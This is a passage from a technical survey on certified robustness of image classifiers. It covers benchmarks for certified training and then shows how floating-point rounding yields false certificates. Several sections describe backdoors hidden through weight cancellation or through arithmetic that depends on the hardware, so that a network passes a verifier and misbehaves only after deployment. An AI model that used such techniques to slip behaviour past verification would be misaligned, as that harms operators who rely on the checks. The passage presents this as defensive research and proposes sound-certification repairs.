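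SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, propagates only part of the allowed region. It runs a gradient attack to find a high-loss input, places a small box of half-width λε around that input, and shifts the box inwards if it sticks out of the allowed region. The fraction λ is chosen in advance. With λ close to 0 the method is almost adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary IBP. In trained networks most inputs to ReLU units are negative, and Müller and colleagues proved that when this holds, halving the box's width more than halves its average width after a ReLU layer.

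MTL-IBP, from 2024, mixes the two bounds directly:

w × IBP loss + (1 − w) × adversarial loss.

The best values of λ and w depend heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues settled on λ = 0.1 and w = 0.01 at 2/255, and on λ = 0.7 and w = 0.5 at 8/255.

Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP minimises a true upper bound on the worst-case loss. This does not affect the certificates, which come from the verifier, but it makes the networks harder to verify. Mao and colleagues checked their networks for 2/255 with three verifiers. Plain intervals certified 54.2% of images for the IBP-trained network and 0.6% for the MTL-IBP one. Adding linear bounds raised these figures to 54.6% and 23.3%. MTL-IBP, the newer method, did better than IBP only with the third verifier, which is much slower because it splits the problem into cases. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, that verifier certified 64.4% of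 images for MTL-IBP and 56.0% for IBP.

Several other settings apply to all these methods:

- **The schedule for ε.** Training starts with a radius of 0 and raises it gradually, because the intervals can explode if the full radius applies from the start. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, CTBench spent 80 of its 160 epochs on this ramp.
- **The training radius.** It can exceed the radius at which the verifier later tests the network. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, CTBench trained every network at 0.2. The certificates still cover only 0.1.
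- **Regularisation.** An ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.5% with no penalty, 56.0% with a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶ and 54.1% with 5 × 10⁻⁶. At 8/255, a weight of 10⁻⁶ lowered it from 35.3% to 34.4%.

### CTBench

Papers on certified training have usually copied scores for competing methods from earlier papers, even when the training schedule, verifier or time limit differed. Mao and colleagues built CTBench to remove these differences. They reimplemented six certified training methods in one library and trained the same seven-layer convolutional network with each. All methods shared the same initialisation, verifier and 1,000-second limit.

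They also corrected a fault in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch of images. Some implementations used different averages for the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses applied to slightly different networks and could not be combined properly.

For each method, Mao and colleagues searched a grid that included six sizes of ℓ1 penalty and four weights for the robust loss, from 0.7 to 1.0. They kept some method-specific settings at or near their published values. Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 combinations of method, dataset and radius. The effects of tuning and corrected code are hard to separate, but Mao and colleagues give one example. For IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.1%. In the new library, the published settings gave 93.18% and tuned settings gave 93.8%.

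In CTBench, older methods gained enough to shrink the newer methods' lead. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points in the published results to 0.15 points, or 15 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP rose from 52.9% to 56.0% and the lead fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points. The newer methods are clearly better at this smaller radius, even against a well-tuned baseline.

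### Searching all the settings at once

A grid search that optimises a single score finds one compromise between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, instead searched for a range of compromises, the Pareto front, for each method. A network is on the front if no other network found is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

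A Bayesian optimiser varied up to 14 settings together, including the optimiser used in training, the learning rate, the ε schedule, the training radius and the strength of the training attack. It chose each new combination from the results of earlier ones and ran 100 trials from each of three random seeds, so each method had 300 trials per benchmark. Fast verifiers scored the trials, and a slower one with a 1,000-second limit checked selected networks from the resulting Pareto front.

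The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. The last column shows the network that Kaulen and colleagues compared with the CTBench result.

| Benchmark | Method | Earlier papers | CTBench | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
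| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
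| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

SABR on Tiny ImageNet improved most, gaining 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy over CTBench. CTBench used λ = 0.4, and its tuning rule only raised λ from the published value. The joint search selected λ = 0.001, a box 400 times narrower, together with a larger training radius. Another SABR network from the same search had a certified accuracy of 28.9%. In CTBench, SABR looks far worse than MTL-IBP on this dataset, but after the wider search it is less than two points behind on certified accuracy and ahead on clean accuracy.

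CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 also did much better. Its best network started with κ = 0.85 and kept more than half of the weight on the clean loss throughout. In the CTBench grid, the clean loss had a weight of at most 0.3, and the tuned value was 0. Part of the gain may have come from dropping a shortcut that CTBench used to save computation. Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 without it because they found that the results were generally better.

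At 8/255, the four methods perform similarly, with highest certified accuracies between 34.8% and 35.7% in the joint search. All four contribute networks to the combined front. Within IBP alone, changing the settings can raise clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.2% while lowering certified accuracy from 35.4% to 28.3%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Gowal and colleagues had already reached about 32% certified accuracy in 2018. The limit may be specific to this family of networks, since SortNet, which uses a Lipschitz design, has a published certified accuracy of 40.4% at the same radius.

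The claim that recent advances are smaller than reported holds less well at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 9.3 points in the published results to 3.7 after the joint search, but on Tiny ImageNet its lead over IBP grew slightly, from 8.2 to 8.9 points. Kaulen and colleagues describe the improvements at small radii as larger than previously assumed, especially in clean accuracy.

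### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Kaulen and colleagues criticise CTBench for favouring certified accuracy over clean accuracy in its tuning. Mao and colleagues say that they maximise certified accuracy and treat any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. The criticism fits the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where CTBench raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 1.3. The joint search found a network with this higher certified accuracy and almost all of the original clean accuracy, so most of the loss in clean accuracy was unnecessary. On Tiny ImageNet, CTBench improved both measures for every method except MTL-IBP.

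A wider search does not always find better settings. On MNIST at 0.3, the joint search reached 93.3% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, compared with 93.9% in CTBench, although the joint search's verifier had only 300 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues also varied w alone in MTL-IBP, starting from the published settings. At 8/255 this gave a front about as good as the full search's, but it requires someone to have already found good values for the other settings.

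Some of the remaining differences are within random variation. Earlier papers often reported the best of three training runs, whereas CTBench's main results use one fixed seed. When Mao and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and MTL-IBP 35.23% with 0.18. The published figures were 34.97% and 35.44%, so at this radius neither the benefit of tuning nor the order of the two methods is clear. At 2/255, IBP averaged 55.3%, above the published 52.9%. Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. Their search trained each combination once, which favours combinations that did well by chance.

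Both benchmarks also choose settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning and the test images kept for the final check. At 2/255 every front was worse than the one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 nearly every one was. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Each certificate for a test image is still a valid proof, but the share of test images certified overstates what the network would achieve on new images.

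These problems affect the latest claims of progress. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced CC-Dist, which trains a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, proposed AD-CERT, which trains the network to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead. They report the highest certified accuracy among ReLU networks, an average of 0.37 points above the best earlier results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

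On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT certified 28.19% of images and CC-Dist certified 27.88%. With an earlier, untuned weight for the robust loss, AD-CERT certified 27.68%, less than CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues also retrained CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with AD-CERT's settings and their own teacher network. It certified 59.8% of images, compared with the published 64.6%, though they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow this gap. They took most of their baselines from CTBench, including 27.7% for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP and certified 30.7% on the same dataset, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

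## Rounding errors in the network and in the verifier

Most robustness proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits and round after almost every operation. These rounding errors can make a certificate false even when the mathematics is correct and the method uses no random sampling.

### How rounding changes a result

The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, and the usual rule rounds it back down. The order of the additions therefore matters:

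(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic both lines give 1. If a classifier returned "A" when this sum was above one half and "B" otherwise, its answer would depend on the order in which the program added the numbers.

Running a neural network consists largely of computing long sums, and software picks the order of addition for speed. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking network computations across different machines, gives three reasons why the same network's results vary: sums run in different orders, software merges several operations into one, and the scheduler divides the work differently. Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the computation and takes development time.

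Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the float32 version sometimes decreases, returning 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. Interval bound propagation relies on the function never decreasing when it checks only the two ends of each interval.

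Rounding affects certification in both the verifier and the network. Rounding errors in the verifier can make it compute a radius that is slightly too large or miss an adversarial example. Rounding errors in the network can make it return a different class near a decision boundary than it would in exact arithmetic. A verifier that calculates with exact fractions removes the first problem but not the second, because its proof still applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the rounded one that runs in practice.

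### The first false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier. It turns the network and the allowed changes into an optimisation problem, and a commercial solver called Gurobi looks for the altered input with the smallest margin. A complete verifier leaves no safety margin, since it certifies an input right up to the point where an adversarial example appears. The attack uses this in three steps:

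1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just certifies it. The target was a point where reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find an altered image, within ε of the darkened one, whose margin is almost zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to this image, without leaving the certified region, until rounding in the running network changes the class.

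The experiment tested 32 images on each of two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Running the convolutional layers with five different programs gave 320 cases, and the attack succeeded in 82 of them. It succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 of 64 with plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor. Each network's weights stayed the same throughout, so the validity of a certificate depended on which convolution routine the software used.

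These false certificates are for the darkened images, not the original test images. The attack also failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds could not certify an input so close to the boundary.

Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves to get false certificates from CROWN. They set its last hidden unit so that in exact arithmetic its output barely stays at zero for every allowed input. The classifier compares this output with a constant score of 10⁻⁷, and rounding errors can lift the output above the constant. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ afterwards gives them ordinary magnitudes.

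In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues chose a network's weights to hide a much larger fault. One unit computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is about 10¹⁷. At that size, even 64-bit float64 can represent only every sixteenth whole number, so the 1 disappears if the program adds it before subtracting ω. The running network subtracts first and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver orders its operations in ways that users cannot easily control, and it treated the unit's output as 0.

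They used this unit as the switch for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input pattern triggers. An MNIST classifier with the backdoor adds one to the digit it would otherwise predict if the top-left pixel of the image is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so a change well inside the verified ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 can trigger the backdoor on any of them. Every test image was therefore misclassified or open to attack, but MIPVerify put the share at 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

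A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. The verifier still gave wrong results in nearly all trials. Their defence changes every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which does not affect normal predictions but stops the two huge terms from cancelling. In about half the cases, this permanently disables the backdoor. In the rest, the verifier can detect it, and in one such network it did so for 98.3% of test images. They offer the defence only against this attack and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

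### Radii that round up

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for false certificates on unaltered test images. They started with linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of w·x + b. The exact ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, which is therefore the largest valid certified radius. Floating-point arithmetic sometimes rounds this radius up. Their attack moves the input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries thousands of similar changes, each differing from the first by at most two floating-point steps per coordinate.

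Checking whether an altered input lies inside the radius requires computing its distance from the original, and this calculation also has rounding errors. Jin and colleagues therefore used two tests. The weak test accepts the distance that ordinary software computes, while the strong test requires a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance to be within the radius.

| Classifier | Source of the certificate | Success, weak test | Success, strong test |
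|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear, up to 100 inputs | exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear SVM, pairs of MNIST digits | exact formula | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| One hidden unit, positive weights | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tried |
| 100 hidden units, ordinary weights | mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | not tried |
| 100 hidden units, positive weights | mixed-integer solver | 60.76% | not tried |

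The rate for random linear classifiers levels off near 50% because the computed radius is too large about half the time. The figures for the linear SVM, a linear classifier trained to keep the two classes far apart, are the highest among 45 models, one for each pair of digits. Under the strong test, the attack failed completely on 34 of them. Much of the success under the weak test may therefore come from rounding in the measured distance rather than from images that are actually inside the radius.

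The neural-network results depend on how the researchers chose the radius, because the verifiers they used only accept or reject a given radius. For each image, the attack took steps of 10⁻⁵ until the class changed, and the researchers then ran the verifier at exactly that distance. The verifier for the ordinary network wrongly accepted 1,531 of 9,671 such distances. An operator who certifies every image at one fixed radius would rarely test a distance so close to the decision boundary.

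The errors can be tiny. One SVM image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the attack found a misclassified image at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. The difference, about 10⁻¹³, is too small to matter in practice. Subtracting the same small constant from every radius would not fix the problem for all models, because Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius is wrong by up to about 1,000. The radii in that example exceed 10¹⁶, so the relative error is still minute, and the example does not show that ordinary radii are badly wrong.

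Jin and colleagues propose rounded interval arithmetic as a repair. The program replaces each number with an interval, rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, and returns the lower end of the final radius's interval. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to 0% under both tests. A theorem guarantees that the reported radius never exceeds the exact one, provided the original method is sound in exact arithmetic. The theorem does not bound the rounding that occurs when the classifier runs on the altered input. They also attacked randomized smoothing, which the next section covers.

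### Exact networks and deployed programs

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, despite the verifier's own rounding errors. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce, and only this second property rules out a false certificate.

Suppose the deployed program computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 in float32 and gets 0. A verifier that uses rounded interval arithmetic in float64 gets the interval [1, 1], because float64 can represent every number involved. This interval contains the exact answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound, but it doesn't contain the program's actual output. A float32 verifier that subtracts before adding 1 also gets [1, 1]. If the verifier uses both the program's precision and its order of operations, it gets [0, 2], which contains the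 program's output of 0.

Copying the program's order of operations works only if that order is known and fixed. Zombori and colleagues point out that a parallel program can group the terms of one sum in exponentially many ways, depending on the hardware, and that a practically sound verifier has to cover all of them. Exporting the network to a standard file format such as ONNX doesn't solve this because, as Manino and colleagues note, such formats leave out many of the details needed to verify an implementation.

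An attacker who designs the weights can exploit this uncertainty. A unit that computes the sum above outputs 0 on one machine and 1 on another, so its output can show where the network is running. Murray describes backdoors that use this effect. The machine's order of summation or arithmetic precision triggers them, so an attacker doesn't have to alter the input. The network can behave correctly in the verifier's arithmetic and misbehave only after deployment. More careful rounding inside the verifier cannot prevent this, because the bounds may already be correct for the exact network.

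### Lipschitz certificates

Lipschitz certificates seem less exposed to rounding than those of complete verifiers, because they usually overestimate how fast the output can change. This leaves a gap between the certified radius and the nearest adversarial example. Murray tested whether the gap is large enough to keep certificates valid despite rounding in the running network. The certificates came from a program by Tobler and colleagues that uses exact fractions and has been formally proven correct, so any false certificate had to come from the network's own arithmetic.

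The first search covered all float32 inputs. It started from a test image, found a nearby point in another class, and repeatedly halved the distance between certified and misclassified points. It found false certificates for ordinary networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Murray stopped after 30 for each. The false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The networks' standard ℓ2 radii are between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger.

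These radii are larger when the arithmetic is less precise. When the same networks ran in float64, false certificates appeared only at radii below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. In float16, which has about three decimal digits of precision, they appeared at radii from 0.0004 to 0.009.

The second search used test images at the standard radii and only allowed altered images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. For all three ordinary networks, a gradient attack on each certified image found no image within the radius that the float32 network put in another class. A certificate at a fixed radius fails only if the rounding errors at the two images together exceed both the margin left over after the check and the excess in the Lipschitz bound. For most images, the rounding errors were far too small to do this.

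Murray then tampered with the networks by adding a constant of one million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer, and a constant to the output layer that almost perfectly cancels the effect in exact arithmetic. This gave the MNIST result described earlier. In float32, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, while numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Summing the inflated values in the output layer therefore produces large rounding errors, which remain after the constants cancel. Constants do not affect a Lipschitz bound, so the certificates hardly change.

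| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ℓ2 radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Added constant | 1 million | 3 million | 4 million |
| False certificates found, ordinary network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False certificates found, tampered network | 24 | 204 | 370 |
| Share of certified test images | 0.25% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

Each tampered network lost less than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy. The counts are lower bounds, since the search can miss cases.

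### A certificate for the network that runs

Increasing the Lipschitz constant cannot repair these certificates. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the running network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let E(x) be an upper bound on how far rounding can move the margin at the original input, and E(ball) an upper bound that holds for every input within ε of it. For any altered input x′ in this region:

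- the running margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus E(ball);
- the exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus Lε;
- the exact margin at x is at least the running margin at x minus E(x).

Combining these gives the new check, which certifies the input if the running margin at x is greater than Lε + E(x) + E(ball) for every competing class.

The program computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives by a factor of roughly its spectral norm, and its own sums add new error. For a sum of n products, the new error is at most ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in float32. This bound is loose, but it holds for every order of addition, so the program does not need to list the orders. For 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, the bound is about 6, so the result must lie between about −5 and 7, which includes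 both the 0 and the 1 found earlier. The program also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can hold.

Running the same network in float64 before deployment can reduce the allowances. This measures how far the float32 values at x differ from more accurate ones and how large the values inside the network actually are. The method adds a small bound on the float64 version's error, so the certificate remains valid.

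The new certifier rejected every false certificate from both searches, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks at the standard radii. The Rocq proof assistant has checked the theorems. The certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof, but its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the verified program by Tobler and colleagues.

### Tampered and honestly trained networks

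The most damaging attacks require control of the weights. This threat is realistic when a company buys or downloads a network and runs a verifier to decide whether to trust it, but it matters less when the same organisation trains, certifies and runs the network. Using such attacks, Zombori and colleagues made all of a network's certificates worthless, and Murray produced false certificates for ordinary images at standard radii. Inspection might catch some of these networks, since a constant of one million stands out in a model with no others like it. But Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can hide extreme scaling factors by spreading them over several layers.

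In honestly trained networks, false certificates occur where the certified radius almost exactly equals the distance to the boundary. Attackers can reach such cases by preparing the original input, as with the darkened images, or by choosing a separate radius for each image. They also need very fine control over the altered input. The random changes of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would disappear if the attacker had to submit an ordinary image file, where pixel values come in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. Murray's search at standard radii found no false certificates, which is consistent with this explanation, although it covered only three fairly small networks.

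For ordinary float32 networks, then, rounding is mainly a gap in the proof and hardly a practical danger. The gap still matters because Murray's ordinary and tampered networks have almost the same exact-arithmetic certificates, so an operator who sees only the certificates cannot tell which network has large rounding errors. Jia and Rinard make a related point about verifying robustness at 0.1 and then claiming it only at 0.09999. That reduction may well be large enough to cover rounding errors, but nobody has proved that it is.

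### The cost of sound arithmetic

The rounding allowance makes the check harder to pass, so fewer inputs are certified. Murray measured this reduction on six float32 networks. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST tasks use handwritten letters and digits.

| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with float64 measurements |
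|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

With the float64 measurements, five of the six networks each lose at most slightly more than one point. The CIFAR-10 network loses 8.4 points with the measurements and 19 without them. It loses more because its input vectors are long relative to the certified radius, and the rounding allowance grows with input length, whereas Lε grows with the radius. The input length plus the radius is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 is slightly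 larger than Lε.

The extra computation is modest. Certifying one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Finding upper bounds on the CIFAR-10 network's spectral norms took tens of hours with exact fractions. Murray does most of the calculation in float64 while keeping a running bound on the rounding error, which takes about 20 seconds and gives almost the same result.

Bound propagation can also account for rounding, but it loses more certified accuracy. Murray compared the new method with GPUPoly, part of an existing verifier called ERAN, on the five image networks. GPUPoly's own float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of them. Even a modified version that undercounts the rounding kept only 3.00% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 41.26% in exact arithmetic. It adds an error term to each product, and these terms compound as the bounds pass through the layers. GPUPoly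 had the easier task, because its ℓ∞ box lies inside the ℓ2 ball, but the networks had been trained for Lipschitz certification, which may favour Murray's method.

A more direct approach is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code written in C, with known correct verdicts and at most 170,000 parameters per network. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh helped little. Most of the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so this approach is not yet usable even for networks as small as Murray's.

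Another option is to make rounding harmless by changing the network. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to coarse, evenly spaced levels. If the gap between possible results is then more than twice the largest rounding error, the program can round each result to its correct value, and the running network exactly matches the one in the proof. The restriction may reduce accuracy, and when they wrote, researchers had done much less work on training and verifying such networks than on ordinary ones.

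Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory probably extends to convolutions, but it does not yet cover the rounding in batch normalisation, residual connections or smooth activation functions. It also assumes standard rounding, which some software doesn't follow. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small float32 values with zero. Murray gives a version of the theory for this case but has not checked it in Rocq. The guarantee also does not cover merged operations or hardware-specific routines.

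Low-precision formats are the largest remaining gap. Hardware makers increasingly support 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic because it is faster. The false certificates for honestly trained float16 networks reached radii of 0.009, within a factor of 16 of the standard CIFAR-10 radius, and neither Murray's method nor GPUPoly certified any input in float16. Many accelerators multiply in 16 bits but add up the products in float32, which produces smaller errors than pure float16. Murray expects that modelling this mixed arithmetic would make sound certificates possible at low precision, but has not yet done so.

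## Rounding and random numbers in randomized smoothing

Rounding errors inside the network can break other certificates, but they do not invalidate those from randomized smoothing, because the smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a float32 network with rounding errors. However, the theorem also assumes that the noisy copies are exact Gaussian draws around the input and that the votes are independent. Real programs can violate both assumptions because they round when they add noise to an image and usually generate random numbers with a deterministic algorithm.

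### Traces of the original input

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that a noisy copy can retain information about the input it came from. They illustrate this with a toy 8-bit number format, which can represent only multiples of 0.25 between 4 and 8 but multiples of 0.125 between 2 and 4. Adding −4.5 to 6.5 gives 2, and adding the next available number, −4.25, gives 2.25. No noise value turns 6.5 into 2.125, so a noisy value of 2.125 rules out 6.5 as the input.

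Ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers have the same kind of gaps, but much smaller. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier whose output depends on these gaps. It takes a noisy value, subtracts a fixed number a, adds a back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the original noisy value. In exact arithmetic, the two are always equal. In floating point, they are nearly always equal when the noisy value was made by adding noise to a, and less often when the noise was added to a different number.

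With a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5, the base classifier assigned class 1 to practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of a. A simple confidence bound gives a certified radius of 1.26, and the standard, tighter bound gives 1.9. Either radius covers every pixel value from 0 to 1. But at an input of 0, the base classifier assigned class 1 to only 46% of the noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0. The certificate is therefore false, because this input is only 0.82 from a.

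The effect is much stronger for images, because the classifier can run the check on every pixel value and return class 1 only if all of them pass. With σ = 1, this gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 3.8 around a chosen CIFAR-10 image. Voráček and Hein raised 512 randomly chosen values of each test image by 1/255, an ℓ2 distance of less than 0.09. The vote for class 1 fell from nearly 100% to 20% or less.

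The smoothing proof fails here because it relies on nearby images sharing most of their possible noisy copies. In floating point, the noisy versions of two nearby pixel values can overlap by slightly less than 99%. If this holds for half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of the first image then gives almost no information about how the classifier votes on noisy copies of the second.

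Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier whose certificates look excellent but are false. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and stored 1,000 test images. If a noisy copy carries the trace of a stored image, the classifier returns that image's group. Otherwise it decides by a single pixel value. It classifies every stored image correctly with a certified radius of 3, although each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A company that knew the test images could attach such a component to an ordinary network, which would handle all other inputs normally.

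Like the most damaging rounding attacks on other verifiers, this attack requires control of the model. The false certificates probably disappear if the program mixes 32-bit and 64-bit calculations. Voráček and Hein found no false certificates for the ordinary networks they tested.

### Sound sampling and its cost

Rounding can be treated as a second, very weak attack, but proving that the base classifier resists it on every noisy copy would require a bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant. For the deep networks used in smoothing, the available bounds lie between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, which is too large for such a proof. Rounding each noisy copy to a coarse grid removes most traces of earlier rounding errors, but the program that generates the Gaussian noise also introduces rounding errors.

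Voráček and Hein avoid both problems by drawing noisy pixel values directly instead of adding noise to an image. They make rounding to whole pixel levels part of the base classifier, so a noisy pixel can take only a few thousand values. The probability of each value is an area under the Gaussian curve, which they calculate as precisely as necessary. The program then draws a uniform 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding noisy value. Very rarely, the integer falls on a boundary where the correct value is uncertain, and the program counts that noisy copy of the image against the candidate class. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet-sized image, the chance of this happening at least once is below 0.0004%.

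The smoothing theorem still applies unchanged, because the new procedure is ordinary Gaussian smoothing of a classifier that rounds its input. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls from 1.26 to 0.6, which is too small to reach the counterexample. Certified accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks stayed within one percentage point of the standard method's, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

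The cost in time depends on whether the operator reuses the noise:

| Seconds per image | Standard method | Sound, noise reused | Sound, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 votes | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 votes | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Reusing one batch of noise for the whole test set keeps each certificate valid at the stated failure probability, but the failures are no longer independent. One unlucky batch could make many certificates wrong at once.

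The method is cheap because image pixels already lie on a grid. For other inputs, the operator can round the input to a grid first and subtract the distance moved from the certified radius. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 0.001, this costs at most 0.028. (The paper prints 0.055, twice what its own formula gives.)

Differential privacy, which protects individuals' data by adding noise to published results, had the same problem earlier. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the lowest digits of floating-point noise can undermine its guarantees. Privacy researchers have since developed discrete noise, most prominently the discrete Gaussian. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that guarantees proved for continuous noise do not automatically hold for discrete noise. An earlier smoothing method by Lin and colleagues used the discrete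 Gaussian, and Voráček and Hein found a false step in its proof. Voráček and Hein instead round a continuous Gaussian to a grid, so they did not need a new proof.

### A disputed attack on ordinary networks

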